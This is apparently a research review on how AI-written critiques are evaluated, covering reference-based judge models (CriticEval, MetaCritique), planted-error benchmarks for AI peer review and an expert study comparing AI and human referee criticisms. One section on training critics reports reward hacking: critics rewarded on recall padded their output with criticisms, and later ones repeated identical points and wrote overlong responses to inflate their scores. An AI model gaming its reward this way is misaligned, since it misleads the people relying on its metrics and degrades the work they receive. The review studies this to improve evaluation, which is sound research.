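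None of these studies tested whether people would judge answers more accurately after reading critiques from models trained on revision success. The results from Xi and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would, because their critics became more helpful to the reviser but remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who trusted a critic that was too reluctant to flag errors would accept too many flawed answers.

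Some evidence points the other way. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, human evaluators compared critiques and gave the main reason for each preference. They found the revision-trained critic's critiques accurate and clear as well as constructive, while the critic trained on preferences between critiques sometimes made false claims or criticised the wrong thing. Accuracy and clarity should also help a person judge an answer, though the evaluators did not have to decide whether an answer was right.

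The revision test also requires a reliable way to score the revised answer. RealCritic has answer keys, and Xie and colleagues can run programs against tests. For the writing tasks, Kim and colleagues use an automatic evaluator and support its results with a small study in which three people compared final responses to 50 prompts. If people cannot reliably judge the original work, the revision may be just as hard to assess.

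## CriticEval and MetaCritique: language models as graders of critiques

When a revised answer is too hard to assess, researchers can have a judge model grade the critique itself. Two designs from 2024 help the judge identify true criticisms. CriticEval gives the judge a trusted critique for comparison, and MetaCritique splits grading into many small yes-or-no decisions.

### CriticEval: grading against a reference

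In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 35 language models as critics on nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and programming. GPT-4 drafted a reference critique of each answer, and human experts reviewed and revised the draft. For mathematics and programming, the team also gave GPT-4 the correct answers, because errors in these tasks were hard to criticise without them.

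GPT-4 grades a new critique by comparing it with the reference, writing out its reasoning and giving a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions set the reference's score at 8, so an equally good critique should score 8, and a better one can score 9 or 10.

Three human experts scored critiques by four models as a check on GPT-4's grades. The team measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the critiques in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with the human scores was 0.66 with the reference and 0.47 without it, while the average for human raters was 0.79. The reference closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and the human average. It barely helped GPT-3.5, whose correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.17. A reference apparently helps only a judge that already understands the answer fairly well.

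Agreement also depended on the subject. Across all the models tested as judges, the average correlation was 0.23 for mathematics and programming but only 0.03 for language tasks such as translation and general chat. Most of these models were much weaker than GPT-4, but the difference suggests that critiques are harder to grade when the work being critiqued has no definite right answer.

GPT-4 scored 7.84 as a critic of single answers, and no other model in the main comparison scored above 6.03. Part of this lead may come from GPT-4 having also drafted the references and done the grading.

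The team also checked whether higher-scoring critiques led to better revisions. InternLM2-20B, an open-weight model, solved 7% of the mathematics and programming tasks when it revised answers using critiques from Llama 2, which scored lowest. It solved 10% with its own critiques and 51% with the reference critiques. This order is as expected, but GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the references, so some of them may have given the solution away and inflated the last figure.

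### MetaCritique: checking one claim at a time

MetaCritique, the method introduced in *The Critique of Critique*, does not need a person to write or edit a reference. GPT-4 carries out every step:

1. Write a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. Split both the reference critique and the critique being graded into single claims.
3. Decide whether each claim in the critique being graded is true, with the reference answer as a guide.
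4. Decide whether the critique being graded states or implies each claim in the reference critique.

Step 3 gives precision, and step 4 gives recall, which here is the share of reference claims that the critique covers. An F1 score combines the two.

The researchers tested the method on 100 flawed answers from 16 datasets, each with one critique by a person and two by models. Two postgraduate students answered the same yes-or-no questions as GPT-4, and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4 agreed with the resulting labels on 85–89% of claims. Another student labelled a sample of the claims and agreed with those labels on 85–90%, so GPT-4 did this narrow job about as well as a person.

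An error rate of around 12% matters more for a single grade than for an average over many critiques, which researchers can correct if they know the rate. If a judge labels 88% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 68% chance of labelling all three claims in a short critique correctly.

On model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human scores. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.38. This comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human scores came from applying the same F1 formula to the students' labels, and the students had worked from GPT-4's references and its division into claims. The 0.90 is good evidence that GPT-4 can apply the scheme as a person would, but much weaker evidence that people who read the whole critiques would rank them the same way. CriticEval's experts did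 give overall scores, which may be one reason its figure of 0.66 is lower.

Human critiques also tend to score lower under this method because they are short. They averaged 3.3 claims, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones and 7.0 for GPT-4's references. People made few false claims, so precision hardly varied between their critiques, and their F1 scores depended almost entirely on how many of GPT-4's points they covered. People had the highest precision of any critic, at 83%, but their average F1 was 64%, below GPT-3.5 at 69% and AUTO-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers, at 71%. The human critics may have missed important flaws, or they may have left out nitpicks that GPT-4 included in its references. F1 cannot distinguish the two because it gives every claim equal weight.

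To see whether the scores predict usefulness, the researchers had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, once with each of the two model-written critiques. The critique with the higher F1 tended to produce the better revision, and relying on precision or recall alone could give worse results. Both GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the revisions. The human comparison is important because GPT-4 had also written the references, graded the critiques and made the revisions, so a bias toward its own kind of advice could have affected every stage.

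### Three F1 scores for one critique

Suppose a critique makes five claims, of which four are true, and covers three of the six claims in a reference. MetaCritique gives it a precision of 4/5 = 0.8 and a recall of 3/6 = 0.5, so

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead measure the overlap between a model's critique and a human one. Let *a* be the number of claims in the model's critique, *h* the number in the human critique, and *M* the number of matches. If each claim can match only one claim on the other side, precision is *M*/*a* and recall is *M*/*h*, which gives

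F1 = 2*M*/(*a* + *h*) = 6/11 ≈ 0.55

The score is lower because the reference doesn't include the critique's fourth true claim. An overlap measure scores that claim the same as the false one.

Li and colleagues' key-point score, which they use in training, ignores claims about points not on its list. If the list consists of the six reference claims, and the critique leaves out three without misstating them, the score is 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

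Now suppose the critic finds five more real flaws that the reference does not mention, and adds a claim about each.

| Score | Original critique | With five more real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Overlap F1 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Key-point F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The critique is now much more informative, but its overlap score has fallen by almost a third. A critic that covered all six reference claims and found six other flaws would score 12/18 = 0.67, while one that copied the reference would score 1.

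This is a small problem when the reference is nearly complete, but it grows as critics improve. CriticGPT found problems in some answers that a human rater had marked as flawless, and an overlap measure based on that rater's comments would have counted all those findings as errors. In MetaCritique, such findings can raise the precision score if GPT-4 judges them to be true. But if GPT-4's reference answer contains the same mistake as the answer under review, it may reject a correct objection. A new finding cannot raise the recall score. *The Critique of Critique* acknowledges a related limit in creative work, where it is very hard to collect every valid criticism.

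Published overlap scores can be low. One of the best critics trained by Li and colleagues, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, had an F1 agreement with human critiques of 0.19, counting only cases in which the critic had chosen the better of two answers. Someone would have to check the critic's unmatched points to learn whether they were false, trivial or flaws that people had missed.

### The shuffled-image control

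Two critiques can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the work being critiqued. Reviewers of two different essays may both ask for a clearer structure and more evidence, and their reviews will get a high similarity score.

Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, tested for this problem with photographs. They collected 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a forum where photographers ask for feedback, and took three human critiques of each photo. Nine models then critiqued the same photos. For 500 of the posts, the models also wrote critiques after seeing the wrong photo or no photo, with the title and the photographer's description unchanged.

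The team represented the general meaning of each critique as a list of numbers and used these to calculate how similar the critique was to the human critiques of the right photo. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

| Critic | Right photo | Wrong photo | No photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 |

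A score that measures something specific to the work should drop sharply when the critic cannot see the work, but here it dropped only a little. Across all models and prompts, seeing the right photo raised similarity by an average of 0.104 over the wrong photo and by about 0.03 over no photo. LLaVA-1.6, a small open-weight model, scored slightly higher without the photo.

Every model did worse with the wrong photo than with no photo, presumably because the critic commented on things that were not in the right photo. A study that used only shuffled photos would therefore overestimate how much the right photo contributes. Based on both controls, Ghiasvand and colleagues attributed most of the similarity to the text of the post and a general style of critique.

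Human critiques of the same photo had an average similarity of 0.514 to one another. GPT-5.5's critiques had a higher average similarity to the human critiques, even when the model had seen the wrong photo. The comparison is inexact because the human figure covers all the posts and is based on comparing each critique with two others instead of three. Even so, a score above the human level does not prove that a critic looked at the photo.

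The controls keep the photographer's description, which may mention the subject or ask about the lighting, so a critique based on it can be specific and useful without the image. Swapping the description as well would give a better estimate of how much similarity comes from style alone.

Direct ratings support the view that the similarity was mostly superficial. Two people rated the similarity in substance of 150 pairs of model and human critiques. The average was 2.59 out of 5, between "mostly different" and "half similar".

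Researchers could apply the same control to a judge model by giving it a critique of a different answer. If the judge still gave the critique a good grade, it would be responding to the critique's style. Kim and colleagues used a similar control in their revision test, where a critique of another draft helped less than no feedback.

### Length, layout and the choice of judge

Judges may also give longer critiques higher scores. Lan and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-4 when it had their concise reference critiques. *MM-CRITIC* also fixes the score of its reference critiques at 8 points, but GPT-4o writes them with access to the correct answers, and GPT-4.1 grades the critiques. In this benchmark, models that wrote longer critiques tended to score higher.

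The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 8.22 for its critiques, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 6.91. *MM-CRITIC* attributes the smaller model's lead to the length of its critiques. The lead is hard to explain otherwise, since the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, at 82.9% and 83.4%.

Length and quality are hard to separate in such a comparison because thorough critiques are usually longer. Using other references, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed the ranking of five critics. GPT-4o's style therefore probably didn't determine the ranking, but all the judges could still be biased toward longer critiques.

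Shortening the critiques gives more direct evidence. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked four judge models whether a model's critique or a human one would be more useful to the photographer. When the researchers cut the requested length from 50–150 words to 30–60, each judge's preference for the models' critiques fell, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The shorter critiques probably also contained less advice, which may explain part of the drop.

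Simple measures of shared wording had the opposite bias. For Gemma 4 31B, one such score rose from 0.101 with no length limit to 0.163 with the 30–60-word limit. Human critiques, which averaged 54 words, scored 0.147 against one another. A developer could therefore raise the shared-wording score by asking for shorter critiques, or the other score by asking for longer ones, without making the critic any more perceptive.

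The choice of judge mattered even more. GPT-4o preferred the critiques of two small models to the human ones in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9–12% of the same pairs. GPT-4o may favour AI-written text in a style like its own, since developers often train small models on its output. The judges evidently agreed far more about the content of the critiques than about which was more useful. When they rated how similar the two critiques were in substance, any two judges were within one point of each other on 98% of pairs.

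*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test judges for such weaknesses. Its software rewrites a text to be longer or shorter, paraphrases it, or changes only its spacing and indentation. A reliable judge should give the new version the same grade. The team tested four judges on student essays and on AI responses to harmful requests, and none was reliable throughout. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested layout changes, the judges' average accuracy was lowest when only the layout had changed.

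These texts were not critiques, and most of the tests used only ten of them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about how well models grade critiques. But the judges were less consistent when they scored essays from 1 to 6 than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts. If the same applies to critiques, scores on CriticEval's ten-point scale are likely to be less consistent than MetaCritique's decisions about single claims.

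### Judge scores as training rewards

A judge's weaknesses matter more when its scores become a training reward, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the critique. Wang and colleagues used such a reward to train models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer.

They first looked for a reliable way to grade the critiques. They labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect, then tested two methods of grading, either asking a model directly whether the critique was correct or having it compare the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

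| Judge model | Direct judgement correct | Comparison with human critique correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The differences are large, though the sample is small. GPT-4o mini did much worse than guessing when it judged critiques directly, which could happen if it accepted nearly every critique in a set where most were flawed. When it had a human critique for comparison, it did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did without one.

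The team then gave the critic a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and 0 for choosing the wrong one. A right choice also earned a bonus if the F1 overlap between the critic's main points and the human ones exceeded 0.5. When the team allowed the bonus for wrong choices too, critique quality stopped improving later in training and sometimes declined.

The bonus led the critic to use words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than a model trained only on its choices, and general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The critiques also led to better revisions by a separate model, which solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems with them, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the model trained only on choices. On mathematics problems, the difference was smaller, 68.4% against 67.0%.

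Some versions of the reward failed. When the team rewarded recall alone, the critic learned to make too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. Recall carries no penalty for extra claims, so the critic could maximize its reward by mentioning everything a person might have mentioned.

F1 should prevent this by penalising unmatched claims, but long training exposed another weakness. The critic began repeating identical criticisms and writing very long responses, and its reward for critique quality rose even as its choices became less accurate.

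The worked example shows how repetition could raise a critique's score. Three of the critique's five claims match the reference, so its overlap F1 is 0.55. If the critic adds ten copies of one matching claim and the judge counts every copy as a match, precision rises from 3/5 to 13/15, recall stays at 1/2, and F1 rises to 0.63. Strict one-to-one matching would count only three matches among the fifteen claims and lower F1 to 6/21 ≈ 0.29. Wang and colleagues instead told the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

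For cases with no human critiques, the team trained a second model to predict the reward. It was accurate at first but became less so as training changed how the critic wrote. Updating it continually on new critiques kept its accuracy high. A judge that agrees well with people before the critic is trained may therefore need retesting on the trained critic's output.

Li and colleagues use their key-point score in the reward instead. They train the model that lists the points on human critiques and keep the model that checks them fixed during training. Repeating a point does not raise the reward, because each listed point counts only once. However, a critic could in principle add plausible false claims about things not on the list without losing reward.

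The team evaluated the trained critics with a separate judge, GPT-5.5, and compared their critiques with human ones. When the Gemma-based critic chose the right answer, 17% of its critiques were unreliable by this measure, compared with 26% without the reward for covering the listed points. An improvement that a second judge confirms is less likely to come from exploiting the first. But Li and colleagues state that a fixed checking model does not rule out reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

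## One hundred errors planted in psychology papers

Judge models can also check critiques against planted flaws. Litvak (2026) used this method in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. He then had general-purpose language models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, review the papers.

### How Litvak planted the errors

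Litvak worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a taxonomy of 62 types of error in experimental psychology. The taxonomy was based on existing checklists and covered statistical mistakes, measures that do not capture what they should, unsupported causal claims and conclusions that generalise too far.

The models caught the first set of errors straight away, so Litvak made harder ones over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required and, in another paper, the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

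The final scores therefore depend on when he stopped. Like the scores on CriticGPT's planted bugs, they are useful for comparing critics on the same errors but are a poor guide to the share of errors a critic would catch elsewhere.

A judge model compared each system's comments with the planted errors and counted only precise matches. Its early matching methods were too simple, and Litvak revised them several times. He spot-checked the matches and the errors but did not verify all 100 errors by hand, so a few may not be real.

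### What recall leaves out

The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The last column below divides the errors caught by the number of comments.

| System | Errors caught | Comments | Caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
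| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The last column nearly reverses the order. Reviewer3 moves from last place to first, and the two GPT-5.5 runs drop to the bottom. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors, but systems that made more comments generally caught more errors.

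GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper, and Reviewer3 made about 12. If an author needs two minutes to check each comment, checking GPT-5.5's review takes about an hour and 40 minutes and reveals seven planted errors, while checking Reviewer3's takes about 25 minutes and reveals three. GPT-5.5 cost only about four cents per error caught, but at two minutes per comment, the author also spends about 14 minutes for each of those errors.

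The last column gives only a lower bound on precision. The original papers had flaws of their own, which nobody had listed, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be right. About 30 of Reviewer3's 125 comments match planted errors, and any number of the other 95 could be right, so its precision could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. For GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the range is 9% to 100%, so GPT-5.5 could be the more precise of the two.

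The ratio also depends on how many errors Litvak chose to plant. A system that makes 704 comments can catch at most 100 planted errors, or 14 per 100 comments, even if all its other comments are true. Reviewer3's maximum was 80 per 100 comments. Litvak acknowledges that experts would have to check each comment to measure precision.

### Errors of omission

Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (recording the plan of a study before running it) and its assurance that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, which a careful reviewer would ask about, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only those that worked.

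An altered sentence often conflicts with something else in the paper, such as a number in a table. A deleted sentence may leave no such conflict, so the critic has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and notice what is missing. Litvak connects the result with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they could see both versions of a document.

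The models in OpenAI's 2022 experiment seemed to have the opposite strength, since most of the extra flaws that raters found with their help were omissions. But those models could compare the summary with its full source text, while a reviewer of a research paper has no such source.

Omissions are very common in published research. *Evaluating the Reporting Quality of 21,041 Randomized Controlled Trial Articles* used an automated tool to check trial reports against CONSORT, a standard checklist of what they should include. Only 9.7% adequately reported the randomisation procedure, and 15.25% reported how the researchers concealed upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling patients. Overall compliance rose from 27.3% in 1966–1990 to 56.1% in 2010–2024.

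A critic could catch more omissions by asking for every item that might be missing, but many of its requests would then be nitpicks. Omissions are also harder to interpret, because a trial report that does not describe its randomisation may come from a trial that randomised patients properly.

### Pooling several critics

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of Litvak's 100 errors, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not reveal additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Of the other systems, Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best single model missed, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

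Litvak describes the systems' errors as only partly correlated. If their misses were completely independent, the chance that all nine general-purpose runs in the table would miss an error would be the product of their separate miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 ≈ 0.0005

That is one error in 2,000, but the models together missed nine in 100. Some errors were evidently hard for all of them, and adding more models of the same kind would probably not help much with those.

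Pooling also combines the comments. The eleven runs in the table produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Together they made seven times as many comments as GPT-5.5 with high reasoning and found 22 more errors. Many of the comments must be duplicates. Merging them would shorten the list considerably, but any false claims that only one system made would remain.

### Errors injected across eight fields

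Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, automated the planting. They collected 74 papers from eight subjects, including genomics, econometrics and computational complexity, and used 24 of them to test the most expensive models. The procedure had five steps:

1. A program finds passages that could hold an error, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments.
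2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites some of them and explains why each new version is wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap or break the formatting.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discards edits that look like typos or are not really errors.
5. A program inserts the remaining errors into the paper.

The team checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged that 33 were valid, two were not errors, and five were ambiguous. If the same proportions hold for the whole set, a critic that caught every valid error and nothing else would have a recall of about 82%. A critic that scored 100% would have objected to some passages that had nothing wrong with them.

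GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the University of Chicago, caught the most errors, at 71.6%. The tool reviews one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper, then merges duplicate comments. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% with a single prompt to review the whole paper, and Reviewer3 caught 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Reviewer3 did poorly because it lists only a few high-priority comments, so recall may not capture its full value.

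An error counted as caught only if the critic's comment quoted the altered text, at least approximately, and a judge model classified the explanation as identifying the same error. This is stricter than matching the location alone.

The best combination caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a reversed sign or a wrong index. The hand check found invalid and ambiguous errors mainly among numerical edits and empirical claims, so some of the missed changes may not have been errors.

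Combining the results of six models in OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%. Litvak notes that the 71.6% is close to his own best result of 71 out of 100. The rankings are also similar, with GPT-5.5 well ahead of Reviewer3 in both studies. But the two percentages are probably close by coincidence, since each depends on how hard the researchers made the errors to find.

### Evidence about false alarms

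Nguyen and colleagues, like Litvak, did not measure precision, but they provide two kinds of indirect evidence. In a separate test on unaltered conference papers, they compared the number of comments on strong and weak papers, using citations, awards and review scores as rough guides to quality. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview averaged 15.8 comments on the strong papers and 22.2 on the weak ones. In pairs of one strong and one weak paper, the weak one received more comments 83% of the time.

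This shows that the number of comments reflects something about a paper's quality, but even the strong papers received nearly 16 each. The count does not show whether those comments describe real but minor flaws or are false alarms.

The other evidence comes from a public website where people could have a paper reviewed by OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A judge model sorted the dislikes by probable reason, and the team checked a sample of its labels:

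| Probable reason for the dislike | Comments |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 |
| Error in reading the file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

The 109 false alarms are 16% of the comments that received a vote and 0.4% of all comments shown. Neither percentage is a reliable false-alarm rate, because users chose which comments to vote on and left 97.5% without a vote. The table is more useful for showing the kinds of complaint. The 43 unreasonable requests for detail show the risk of training a critic to look harder for omissions.

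### Clinical trials and a comparison with people

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues released a study of planted errors in reports of clinical trials. They tested 15 language models on two sets of manuscripts, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. One set came from an older experiment on human reviewers. The other contained reports of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error added, to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers.

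Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. The weakest model caught 53% of the errors. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 caught 96% overall and 99% in the newer papers, while human reviewers caught about 27%. The high score on the newer papers is good evidence that Opus 5.5 was not simply recalling the old experiment. The judges came from the same developer as the top-scoring model and could have been biased in its favour, although a fixed key leaves less room for such bias than an overall rating would.

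The comparison with people is imperfect. The 27% comes from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers assessed three trial reports without knowing that they contained planted errors, so the human figure covers only the older set. Those reviewers may also have noticed errors but left them out because they had already found enough reasons to reject the paper.

Both news accounts report how many errors the models caught but not how many false alarms they raised, so the 96% score could have come from a short, accurate review or a very long list of objections. The score also can't be compared directly with the 71 in Litvak's study, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Litvak tested and Litvak had replaced the errors that models caught easily.

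### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors are usually specific and local, because someone has to insert them without rewriting the paper. Many real criticisms concern the whole work. A lack of novelty, for example, is hard to plant in a good paper. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of conference paper reviews, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other paper-level matters. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the clinical trial experiment has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences.

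Because language models wrote the errors, recall may also overstate how well critics do on the errors that worry experts. A model may tend to invent the kinds of mistake that models easily notice. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark. Their hand check found that most of the planted errors were genuine, but it does not show that the errors were typical.

Litvak spread his errors evenly over his categories, although some types must be much more common than others in real papers. He considers estimating the real distribution by running critics on ordinary papers and correcting for what they miss. If critics catch 10% of planted errors of some type, the correction multiplies the number they report in ordinary papers by ten. As he notes, this fails for types that no critic catches. It also multiplies false alarms. If critics report five errors of that type and three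 are invented, the estimate is 50 instead of 20.

Natural errors aren't artificial the way planted ones are, but someone still has to find them. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The mistakes such a checker finds can show what real errors look like, but they can't be used to measure its recall because they don't include the ones it missed.

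Corrections and retractions provide a more independent record of errors, since someone identified the problem before the test. Researchers have also tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, a public repository of research papers. None of the three planting studies used such a record. These records contain only errors that someone noticed and acted on, much like the natural bugs in CriticGPT's test set, and the correction notice may have been in a model's training data. Some papers are retracted for fabricated data, which a reviewer may not be able to detect from the text alone.

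## Forty-five scientists rate criticisms of Nature-family papers one by one

Litvak could not measure precision because experts would have had to check every comment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) arranged such a check in 2026. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals.

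The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The CMU team took the human criticisms from first-round referee reports that the journals had published, and split them into single points. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. All three were leading models in December 2025 but have since been overtaken. They could read supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, but could not access the publishers' sites, where the real referee reports were.

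Each scientist rated only papers they felt qualified to judge. For 27 papers, a second scientist also rated every criticism. The scientists made 3,868 ratings in all and spent about seven minutes per rating on average, including time to read the paper.

### Three questions in a fixed order

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt meant "no".
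2. Is it significant? A point that would help improve the paper scored 2, a minor one such as a typo scored 1, and one that the review would be better without scored 0.
3. Does the criticism give enough evidence or reasoning to support it?

The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had judged it correct, and they judged its evidence only if it scored above 0 for significance. The CMU team calls a criticism fully positive if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

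Two examples show why it helps to ask about truth and importance separately. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist rating the comment agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because researchers at CERN normally keep them internal. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. A single helpfulness label would not distinguish the first comment, which is true but unhelpful, from the second, which is false.

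The order of the questions also affects what the scores mean, because each later score covers only the criticisms that passed the earlier questions. In this table, "best human reviewer" means the reviewer the scientist chose as best for each paper.

| Ratings | Best human reviewer | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 | 384 |
| Correct and scoring 2 for significance | 570 | 260 |
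| Fully positive | 544 | 259 |

Across all these ratings, average significance was 1.38 for the best human reviewer and 1.60 for GPT-5.2. These averages leave out incorrect criticisms, so a critic that makes many false claims can still score high if its few correct ones are important. If each incorrect criticism counted as 0, the averages would be 1.29 and 1.39, and the gap would shrink from 0.22 to 0.10.

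### Fewer correct criticisms, but more important ones

The team's main results average the ratings within each paper first, so that papers with long reviews don't count more than others.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
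| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models were correct less often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2's lead in fully positive criticisms has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 20 percentage points. The smaller leads of the other two models could be due to chance.

The scientists chose the best human reviewer after rating the individual criticisms, so a reviewer whose criticisms happened to get generous ratings was more likely to be chosen. This probably raises the figures in the top row, which would make GPT-5.2's overall lead more impressive but may also exaggerate the models' disadvantage in correctness.

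The scientists' written comments help to explain both results. The team sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews. In 54, the scientist objected that the model did not know what was normal in the field, and in 46 that its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In another 37, the scientist objected that the model called something missing when it was in the paper. The team attributes these errors to the agents losing details as they summarised long inputs, which they had to do while working.

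Of 132 comments about strengths, 45 praised the models' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised their reading of the code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of a formula the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism wrote that they did not regularly check code because it would take too long.

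### Short lists against long ones

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, a limit the human referees did not have. They also had instructions to include only significant problems, put the most important first and drop any they were unsure of. The best human reviewer made about ten criticisms per review, and GPT-5.2 made about four.

The CMU team describes the limit as a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, but it could just as well help them, because a critic that offers only its best points will have a higher average. If five of a referee's ten criticisms are fully positive, the referee scores 50%. If an editor kept only those five, the score would be 100%. Averaging within each paper does not remove this effect.

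The best human reviewer received 544 fully positive ratings, more than twice GPT-5.2's 259. (A criticism with two raters counts twice in both totals.) That is about five useful criticisms per human review and between two and three per GPT-5.2 review. The human reviews also received more ratings that were not fully positive, 595 compared with 183. An author who wants as many useful suggestions as possible would do better with the human review, while one with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's.

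The scientists were less favourable to the models when they judged whole reviews. CMU Paper Reviewer reports that they judged GPT-5.2's review to match or exceed the best human one on 48.6% of papers, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best human review was therefore judged better than GPT-5.2's on slightly more than half the papers, even though GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were fully positive more often. This would be expected if scientists valued the number of useful points as well as their average quality. But they recorded their opinions by ticking boxes, so a skipped box counted against the model.

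A later test gives some evidence that the limit did not help the models much. When the team raised the limit from five to fifteen criticisms for GPT-5.4, the model wrote 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6, and the share rated fully positive rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. However, a judge model made these ratings, and even the longer reviews were shorter than those of the best human reviewers. The comparison would be fairer if human referees named their five most important criticisms and only those were rated.

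### What the raters knew about authorship

The scientists knew they were rating both human and AI reviews, and could easily tell them apart. Their forms referred to "AI Reviewer 1" and so on. The AI criticisms also had a fixed layout, with a main point followed by quotations and comments, while the human ones were ordinary paragraphs. Some scientists mentioned "the AI reviewer" in their comments on individual criticisms.

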